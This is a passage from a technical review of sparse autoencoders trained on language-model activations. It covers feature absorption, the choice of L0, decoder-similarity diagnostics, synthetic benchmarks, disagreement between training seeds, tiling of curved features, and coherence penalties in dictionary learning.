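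Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. This reduces absorption, but it means those latents form a very narrow SAE. In a toy hierarchy with one parent and three children, giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25 made the errors that absorption and narrowness cause in the parent's encoder roughly cancel. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight can't always balance these errors for every feature.

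### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features together if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, first tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the correlated feature, positive or negative according to the sign of the correlation. The atoms didn't mix when the features were uncorrelated. Training started from the true dictionary, so a bad starting point can't explain the mixing.

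The larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations, unequal frequencies and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 nevertheless reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary held to the same sparsity, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given L0, which is standard practice, would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

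A theorem in the same paper explains the mixing for two perpendicular features and a tied SAE that has no biases and lets only one latent fire. Tilting the first atom slightly towards the second feature reduces the error on inputs that contain both features by an amount proportional to the tilt. On inputs that contain only the first feature, it adds an error proportional to the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. In the paper's example, 40% of inputs contain the first feature alone and 40% contain both. The true atoms leave an average squared error of 0.4, and the best tilt lowers it to 0.15. The absorbed dictionary would have no error, because the second feature never occurs alone.

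The L0 at the start of training also affects which features an SAE learns. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

### Decoder similarity as a diagnostic

Mixed atoms share components, so they resemble one another more than the true atoms do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms,

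$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

In the 50-feature experiment, it was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features had only 40 dimensions, so that their true directions overlapped. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well small groups of latents predict labelled concepts, gave its best results at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure. An L0 of 200 is also more than eight times the 24 active atoms that the coherence bound could cover at Gemma 2 2B's width.

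The average is useful for comparing SAEs of the same width on the same data, but a dictionary that minimizes it can still be wrong. The SAE with 25 latents still showed hedging at the minimum, and the perpendicular mixtures in *Broken Latents* would score as well as the true features. On Gemma, the curve also has a long flat stretch, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. The average also doesn't detect duplicates, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, and a thousand pairs of exact copies would raise the average by only 0.000002. Mutual coherence would reveal the copies but may miss mild mixing throughout the dictionary.

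A good diagnostic isn't necessarily a good training objective either. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary's error was 2.15 lower than the true one's, and a penalty on similarity would have to outweigh this difference for the true dictionary to have the lower total loss. When L0 is raised to 11, mixing features no longer lowers the error.

### Crowded directions and unequal frequencies

The experiments described so far used true directions that were perpendicular or nearly so. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 3,200 directions drawn at random in 100 dimensions. The features are independent, and 20 are active on average. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match, so failures can't be caused by correlated features or by the wrong number of latents or L0. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's decoder vector has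 a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature's direction.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although these three architectures explained about 67% of the variance of the activations. TopK's success shows that the data determine the feature directions, so crowding doesn't make recovery impossible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

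They then let the feature frequencies vary from about three in a million to 6%, keeping the average number of active features at 20. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three architectures recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Every architecture explained about 71% of the variance. The higher recovery of common features fits the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for sufficiently common features.

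The features in this experiment are extremely crowded. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs often have 32 latents per dimension, but overlap depends mostly on the number of dimensions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's highest cosine with any other averages about 0.36. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would take more than $10^{60}$ random directions to produce the same crowding. The restricted isometry condition requires a number of dimensions that grows like $k\log(m/k)$, which is about 101 here before its constant, so 100 dimensions are at best barely enough. Unless a model's features lie in tight clusters, the near-total failure at equal frequencies is weak evidence about language models. The loss of rare features is more likely to carry over, since it cut TopK's recovery by more than half with the crowding unchanged.

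### All the conditions broken at once

*SynthSAEBench* combines these difficulties on a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in Gemma 2 2B. On average, 34 features are active at once. Their base frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees in which a child occurs only with its parent and siblings never occur together. The features also have weak random correlations. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than there are features.

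One score is the average cosine similarity between atoms and features after the best one-to-one matching. Another is the F1 of each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder vector. F1 combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both, with an F1 of up to 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs ranked in the middle, with similar scores.

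Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on feature recovery. They encode much like orthogonal matching pursuit, whose recovery guarantee applies only to a known dictionary. When the dictionary is also learned, the stronger encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct activations with the wrong atoms. Bricken and colleagues had a related concern about strong solvers.

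Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the properties separately, at an L0 of 25 in most cases:

| Property | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of directions | 1,536 down to 256 dimensions | Less variance explained, except by matching pursuit, which explains more and recovers less |
| Strength of correlations | Scale of 0 to 0.25 | F1 falls slightly; most architectures explain more variance |
| Number of correlation patterns | 1 to 100 | Almost none |
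| Variation in feature strength | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 10 | Atoms match better, but F1 falls |
| Overall frequency | All features rarer, L0 reduced to match | Same ranking of architectures |
| Depth of hierarchy | Maximum depth of 6 instead of 3 | Same ranking of architectures |

When a feature's strength varies across inputs, its direction is easier to learn because the feature is very strong on some inputs, but its firing is harder to detect because a very weak feature can look like interference. The local-minimum theorem of Jenatton and colleagues excludes the weak cases by requiring that nonzero coefficients never come close to zero.

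To measure how much of the error is unavoidable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. The coherence bound guarantees recovery of at most three active atoms for a dictionary with cosines of 0.15, yet the classifiers detected most features almost perfectly with 34 active. At this level of crowding, the overlap of the true directions therefore explains little of the SAEs' shortfall. The rest comes from learning without labels and with too few latents.

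### Why recovery scores don't compare

A recovery of 7–9% in one experiment and an F1 of 0.88 in another are not directly comparable. If every feature had a match with a cosine of 0.79, recovery would be 0% under the 0.8 threshold in *Sanity Checks*, but the average matched cosine would be 0.79. *Sanity Checks* also counts all 3,200 features, while *SynthSAEBench* averages over 4,096 matches or latents, so an SAE could score perfectly on *SynthSAEBench* and still miss three quarters of the benchmark's features.

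Scores can disagree even on data from one generator. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin in which the score for atoms and the score for firing peaked at different values of L0. In the same audit, dictionaries that all scored above 0.99 on a standard probing test had average matched cosines ranging from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary with 4,096 true directions and their exact coefficients also ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on one common benchmark score.

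The scores are even harder to interpret without known features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some parts at or near their random initial values. One variant has a frozen random decoder, and another has a frozen random encoder. A third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The last column measures how well editing the latents changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

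| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a test of how well latents' firing could be predicted from written descriptions of them, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found real features. This is fair, but the constrained SAEs are less random than they sound. The variant that matches the trained SAE differs from test to test, and everything that isn't frozen still learns. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction, which is far above chance. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder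 frozen at random values did much worse than trained ones in a test of precise control over a known circuit in GPT-2 small.

A random decoder also scores very well on coherence, even though its atoms are untrained. Among 73,728 directions drawn uniformly in 2,304 dimensions, each direction's highest cosine with any other is only about 0.1 on average.

### Which broken condition does the most damage

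No experiment varies all the conditions on one scale, and none removes only the hierarchy from *SynthSAEBench*. The smaller experiments still suggest that hierarchy is the most serious problem for the latents an SAE does learn. It damages them even when the feature directions are perpendicular and there is one latent per feature. Tied weights prevent this in toy data, but not in SAEs that are too narrow.

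Too low an L0 can do wider damage, since it affected every latent in the 50-feature experiment, but researchers can change it. Non-hierarchical correlations between features did no visible harm when width and L0 were right. When there are too few latents, or too few can be active at once, these correlations determine which features mix. Such a shortage probably always occurs with language models.

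Unequal feature frequency mainly causes SAEs to omit features. It caused the largest drop in an SAE that otherwise worked, with TopK falling from 99.9% to 43%. Rearranging the atoms' angles would not supply the missing examples of rare features.

Coherence of the true directions caused the most complete failure. This happened in three architectures with equally frequent features, but only when the directions were far more crowded than random directions would be in a language model. At the more plausible level in *SynthSAEBench*, coherence seems to matter less than how features co-occur and the shortage of latents.

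## Measurements on dictionaries trained on language models

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can't score a dictionary trained on one as they would a dictionary trained on synthetic data. They can instead check latents against an easily labeled property, compare dictionaries with one another, or look for similar atoms within a single dictionary.

### First letters

Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their labelled property, the source of the "starts with S" example. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the model's activation on "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the inner product of an activation with a learned direction and compares it with a threshold. The probe's direction serves as a proxy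 for the true feature direction, and its correct classifications on the remaining words indicate where the feature is present.

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the model. Chanin and colleagues used those with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, at many levels of sparsity. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. No SAE matched the probe's F1. At a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right words. At a high L0, they missed fewer right words but fired on many wrong words. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best value varied by letter. Both ranges are well below about 200, the L0 at which probes on small groups of latents did best on the same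 model.

A letter latent can miss words because the feature has split into recognisable pieces. Chanin and colleagues looked for these pieces with k-sparse probing. They trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as another piece. In one SAE at layer 0, a second latent raised the F1 for L by about 0.08, because one latent fires on words with a small "l" and the other on words with a capital "L". Further latents for L added less than 0.01 each, as did every extra latent for N, so the exact threshold matters little. Letters split more often in sparser SAEs.

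Absorption is what remains after this search for pieces. The absorption rate of a letter comes from five steps:

1. Find the $k$ latents that k-sparse probing assigns to the letter.
2. Collect the words on which the probe is right but all $k$ latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer. The answer's strength is the logit of the correct letter (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25. A latent's contribution is the drop in this strength when its value is set to zero.
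4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's contribution exceeds all others by at least 1 and its decoder vector has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words on which the probe correctly detects the letter.

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main latent for "starts with S" has an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on the word "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction. Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's answer by more than 6, while removing any other latent weakened it by less than 0.5. When the researchers first projected the probe direction out of the "short" latent's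 decoder vector, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The component along the probe direction therefore supplies the first-letter information that the main latent would otherwise supply. If the two latents' decoder vectors share only the probe direction, their cosine is about 0.07, too low for a search for similar atoms to find them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, as the theory and the toy experiments predict, and showed no clear trend across layers. The metric may exaggerate the trend with sparsity, because it counts only words that the letter latents miss, so a latent that fired on every word would have an absorption rate of zero. Letter latents at a high L0 fire on many wrong words,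 which may explain part of their low absorption rate.

In other respects the rate is probably too low. It ignores cases in which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, and changing the activation on the word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe a variant that doesn't require the model's answer. For an activation $a$ and a probe direction $d_p$, it measures the share of the probe reading that latent $j$ supplies,

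$$\frac{f_j\,\langle d_j, d_p\rangle}{\langle a, d_p\rangle},$$

and counts absorption when this share is large enough. The shares of several absorbing latents can be added together, and the main latents may keep a small share. SAEBench, a benchmark suite that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, uses a metric of this kind, which works at every layer and includes partial absorption. The cost is that it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbed component.

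### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries to find out whether a larger one adds information or only divides up what a smaller one already contains. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. A latent from one SAE can be added to another without adjustment because a reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched SAE adds it twice.

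Decoder similarity predicted fairly well whether adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one would reduce the error. Latents whose highest cosine with any atom of the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce it, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE are new relative to the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its highest cosine with any atom of the smaller SAE is not much above 0.3. When it fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs.

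The other 879 latents in the larger SAE resemble latents in the smaller one. Since the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, some of those must have more than one counterpart, as splitting predicts. Replacing groups of the smaller SAE's latents with their counterparts almost always lowered L0, so the counterparts describe similar content with fewer active latents. Some counterparts resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which composition can explain but splitting alone can't.

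Leask and colleagues looked for composition directly by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-atoms, using four on average. The atom for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-atoms for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The atom for rugby includes meta-atoms for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Absorption would leave letter components like these in the atoms for specific words.

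The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. Choosing four atoms out of 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of the variance of random directions in 768 dimensions, so the decoder vectors share components. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-atoms also resemble the atoms of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. These results don't establish that the meta-atoms are the true features. A meta-SAE is trained to favor sparse codes, like any other SAE, so it can also absorb and combine features, and it leaves 45% of the variance unexplained.

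### The same training with a different seed

If an SAE found the true features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs of 32,768 latents on an intermediate layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired the latents of two runs one to one, using a standard algorithm that maximizes the average cosine between partners. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both.

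Two training runs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell so slowly as the number of runs grew that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

Overlap between runs depended on the settings:

| Change | Effect on overlap between runs |
|---|---|
| More latents | Lower |
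| More active latents per input | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |

On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. But Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. Their SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty, a setting in which Paulo and Belrose also found much more overlap. High overlap isn't evidence of accuracy, since all runs can share the same faults.

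Many of the latents that appear in only one run are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description predicted its firing with a score of 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of foreign words. Latents shared by more runs had better scores on average, but a single run evidently misses many interpretable features.

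The latents that fired least often were the most likely to be unique to one run, which fits the theorem of Peng and colleagues about common features. If the theorem's guarantee covers only about $\sqrt m$ features, it covers a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so wider SAEs should agree less across runs. Absorption seems a less likely cause of the disagreement, because it becomes rarer as the number of active latents rises, yet the overlap between runs falls.

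One-to-one matching can exaggerate the disagreement when one run has a single latent where another has two. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent match several others in part. They weight each latent by its average squared activation (its energy), then distribute the weights of one dictionary over those of the other so that matched latents fire as similarly as possible overall. This can show that one latent corresponds to only part of another. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, for example, 99% of the weight of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single latent in another run, but made up only 55% of that latent's weight.

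Disagreement remained even under this more lenient comparison, concentrated in weak or rare latents. In SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 latents on three small models, the lowest-energy latents, which together supply 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total matching cost. The highest-energy latents, which together supply half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

### What similar decoder vectors mean

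Exact copies seem to be uncommon within a single dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured each atom's highest cosine with another atom in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. The values were much higher than for random directions, but few were extreme. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The researchers examined these latents in one SAE, which has 262,000 latents, and found that all the neighbours were dead on a sample of 250 million tokens. Such pairs push mutual coherence almost to its maximum, but the two latents are never active on the same input. In an image model, by contrast, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour.

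Pairs of latents that are only loosely similar are much more common. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, counted pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 across more than 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. In the typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many similar partners as the average active latent. In SAEs with a plain ReLU, about 20 of the 100 most dominant latents belonged to such a pair, and the top 100 contained 296 pairs on average. Twenty latents can form at most 190 pairs, so these averages must combine a few SAEs that have large groups of similar latents with many that have hardly any.

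Whether such pairs are redundant depends on when the latents fire. Zhang and Wang compared pairs of similar atoms with pairs of dissimilar atoms from the same SAE whose latents fire about equally often:

| How the two latents fire | Criterion | Cosine of 0.7 or more | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Each fires on at least 80% of the other's inputs | 27% | 2% |
| One inside the other | At least 80% in one direction, at most 60% in the other | 16% | 1% |
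| Separately | At most 20% in both directions and 10% of all their inputs combined | 22% | 80% |
| Partly together | All other pairs | 35% | 17% |

Similar atoms fire together far more often than dissimilar ones, but only about a quarter of the similar pairs appear to represent the same feature. The 2% in the last column may include features split between two atoms, which no comparison of decoder vectors would detect.

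Leask and colleagues had found a much closer relation between the two kinds of similarity. For latents from different SAEs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly they fired. The two findings can both hold because nothing in separate training runs discourages latents in one SAE from duplicating those in another, whereas two latents in the same SAE that always fire together use two active latents where one would do. A sparsity limit therefore tends to leave pairs within an SAE that share a direction but fire on different inputs.

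Zhang and Wang call this division "sharding" when the latents have similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors, and fire on mostly different inputs. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder vectors and 0.21 between their encoder vectors. On a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, such as "The committee's primary". The two vectors raised the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts on average (0.56 and 0.61). The pattern of changes across prompts was also almost the same, so at least for this word, the latents have nearly the same effect although they fire in different contexts.

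Some pairs of latents with similar atoms look like duplicates but are clearly pieces of a split feature, divided along ordinary grammatical distinctions. Similar atoms therefore don't by themselves justify replacing a pair with one latent. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read examples of when each latent fires, without telling it which pairs had similar atoms. It judged each pair twice, and consistently identified two subtypes of one category in 13% of the similar pairs, compared with 3% of the dissimilar pairs. One similar pair, for example, separates "they" from "he" and "she". The percentages are rough, because in more than half of all cases the examples were insufficient for a judgement.

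A cosine threshold of 0.7 can't separate duplicate atoms from accurate atoms for related features like these. Two accurate atoms reach 0.7 once the part they share is about 1.5 times as long as the part specific to each. The best threshold also varies between dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues repeated their stitching on Gemma Scope, a cosine of 0.4 best separated new latents from familiar ones.

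Even a cosine near 1 doesn't guarantee similar effects on the model. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two atoms proportional to $u + \varepsilon v$ and $u - \varepsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the cosine is 0.98. If the later layers ignore $u$ and respond to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions, and merging them would remove the $v$ component that affects the output.

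### Tiles on a curved feature

All of these interpretations assume that a feature is a single direction, but some features seem to be curved. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that when texts differ in a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on those texts lie along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds). Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's predictions smoothly. Similar atoms could then cover neighbouring ranges of values on the same curve.

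Michaud and colleagues demonstrated tiling by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points of the unit circle, where four latents along the positive and negative axes are enough to reconstruct every point. With 8 or 24 latents, the atoms spread out around the circle and each fired on a shorter arc, which lowered the loss slightly further. Evenly spaced neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71 when there are 8 atoms and 0.97 when there are 24. Dorrell's argument about rays predicts the same behaviour.

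If a common curved feature keeps rewarding extra tiles, it could use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. The $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and a feature with $n$ latents contributes a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ whenever it occurs. The best division of $N$ latents then depends on which exponent is larger. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

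$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

so an ever larger share of the dictionary goes into tiling. In one simulation of this kind, with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs are in this situation depends on exponents that nobody knows. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank to the power $-0.57$ or $-0.74$. They inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, which would favour tiling. But in their formula the power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be about $-0.43$ or $-0.26$, which would favour new features over tiles. Either way, the estimate assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature, which is the question at issue.

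Experiments by Michaud and colleagues provide a stronger argument against tiling. When the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2 instead of all having length one, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic because features occur at different strengths. The single-pass encoder probably explains the result. A latent that fires on points of length 0.5 in one direction must also fire on points of length 2 up to 75° away on either side, so it can't cover only a narrow tile. The experiments didn't include TopK SAEs, which don't have this limit.

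Two latents per dimension means one for each direction along an axis. Sun and colleagues found such opposite pairs among frequently active, or dense, latents. When they removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned few dense latents, which suggests that the pairs reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish tiling from "capture", in which the same few atoms span the whole subspace around a curve and fire on every point of it. They prove that an ideal sparse solver captures a curve in a $k$-dimensional subspace if $k$ of the atoms span that subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. This last condition is the coherence bound for a known dictionary in another form, and adding tiles violates it. In their synthetic data, with 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, SAEs came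 closest to capture at about four active latents. With many more active latents, several redundant atoms fired on each point without specialising in any range, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs trained on language models also mix tiling and capture.

Tiles rarely fire together, whereas atoms that capture a curve do. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search for curved features by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. This method recovered the true groups of atoms on synthetic data, and they warn that comparing directions alone may fail to do so.

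They also suggest that curved features explain why training runs disagree, since each run can choose a different set of tiles or axes for the same curve. This can explain only part of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured. If two runs cover a $d$-dimensional subspace with pairs of opposite atoms along perpendicular axes, every atom in one run has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt d$ with some atom in the other. In a plane that is 0.71, which passes the decoder threshold of 0.7. For a latent's nearest counterpart to have a cosine of only 0.1, the subspace would need at least 100 dimensions.

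Tiles do not account for the closest pairs in Gemma Scope either. Neighbours with a cosine above 0.97 would require at least 26 active tiles around a single circle, but the neighbours that Michaud and colleagues examined were dead. The live partners fire mostly on single digits and letters, so Michaud and colleagues guess that a curve may have attracted both latents earlier in training, before one of them died.

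### How far the scores can be trusted

The absorption rate is robust to changes in how it is defined. Chanin and colleagues report similar results when the lead required of the absorbing latent is set anywhere from 0.5 to 3. Comparing the correct letter with the strongest incorrect letter, instead of the average incorrect letter, hardly changed how the rate varied with L0. But these checks all use the same spelling task, so they provide little evidence about other features. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their Pythia SAEs, but they note that the metric may not suit the part of the network they studied.

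Scores based on written descriptions are less reliable. Zhang and Wang tested them on 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the latent's strong and medium activations. Scoring based only on whether a latent fires rated the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80. Scoring based on predicting the strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and scoring based on ranking three examples by strength did so for all 80. Paulo and Belrose also used firing-only scores for latents unique to one run, so their results show that a description covers the right texts but not that it explains how strongly the latent fires.

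Zhang and Wang found with their ranking test that dominant latents are slightly harder to describe than the rest. Rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for dominant latents and 64.1% for the others. The difference persisted among latents that fire about equally often, but it didn't extend reliably to larger models. Dominant latents did worse in 75% of the SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42–50% of those on three Qwen3 models, as expected if there were no difference.

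Chanin's audit on synthetic data showed that probing accuracy also has problems. Leask and colleagues probed GPT-2 small with single latents on eight datasets and found that no dictionary size was best across all of them. A good probing score shows that a latent is useful for predicting a particular label, but the latent may still be absorbed, split or composite.

Better scores would not settle every question. For example, the latent for "they" and the latent for "he" and "she" have atoms with a cosine of 0.76, but they never fired on the same token in the texts used to check them. The model may have one direction for third-person pronouns and further directions for singular and plural, in which case both atoms are composites and the dictionary has lost the general feature. Or the model may have two separate features with similar directions, in which case both atoms are correct. Because the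 two kinds of pronoun never occupy the same token, the activations would be the same in both cases, and the dictionary would reconstruct them equally well. Adding the shared direction to the model's activations could show whether later layers respond to it, but they might do so in both cases.

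## Training experiments that penalise similarity between all decoder vectors

Composite atoms, and some absorbed ones, have a high cosine similarity with the atoms whose directions they contain. An obvious remedy is to add a term that penalises similarity between atoms to the training loss. Comparing dictionaries trained with and without this term can also show whether lowering similarity reduces the number of faults, which cannot be determined from measurements on finished dictionaries alone.

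### The penalty in signal processing

Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann (2012), in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence*, trained dictionaries by minimising

$$\|X - DC\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\|D^\top D - I\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $X$ are the signals, the columns of $C$ are their sparse codes, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The Gram matrix $D^\top D$ contains the inner product of every pair of atoms, so for atoms of length one, the second term is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs. The weight $\gamma$ on this term controls how strongly similarity is penalised.

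Penalising similarity between atoms usually worsens the fit to the training data, because a dictionary can use sparser codes if it has many similar atoms where the signals are dense. The fit to new data can still improve, because the penalty limits overfitting. Sigg and colleagues trained 1,000 atoms on 30,000 snippets of one person's speech, and the penalised dictionaries gave smaller errors on new recordings for the same number of active atoms. SAEs would probably benefit less. The speech dictionary had 30 training examples per atom, whereas in an SAE with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 70 and 500 million training tokens, the average latent fires more than 500,000 times.

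Two older repairs worked less well on the speech data. The first takes an atom that is too similar to another and replaces it with a badly reconstructed training example. However, replacements made at the same time can resemble each other, and the dictionaries became less evenly spread. The second rotates the atoms in each pair that is too similar away from each other. This can push an atom towards a third one, so the procedure repeats until no pair exceeds the similarity limit. With a limit of 0.1, not far above the Welch bound of 0.07 for that dictionary, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

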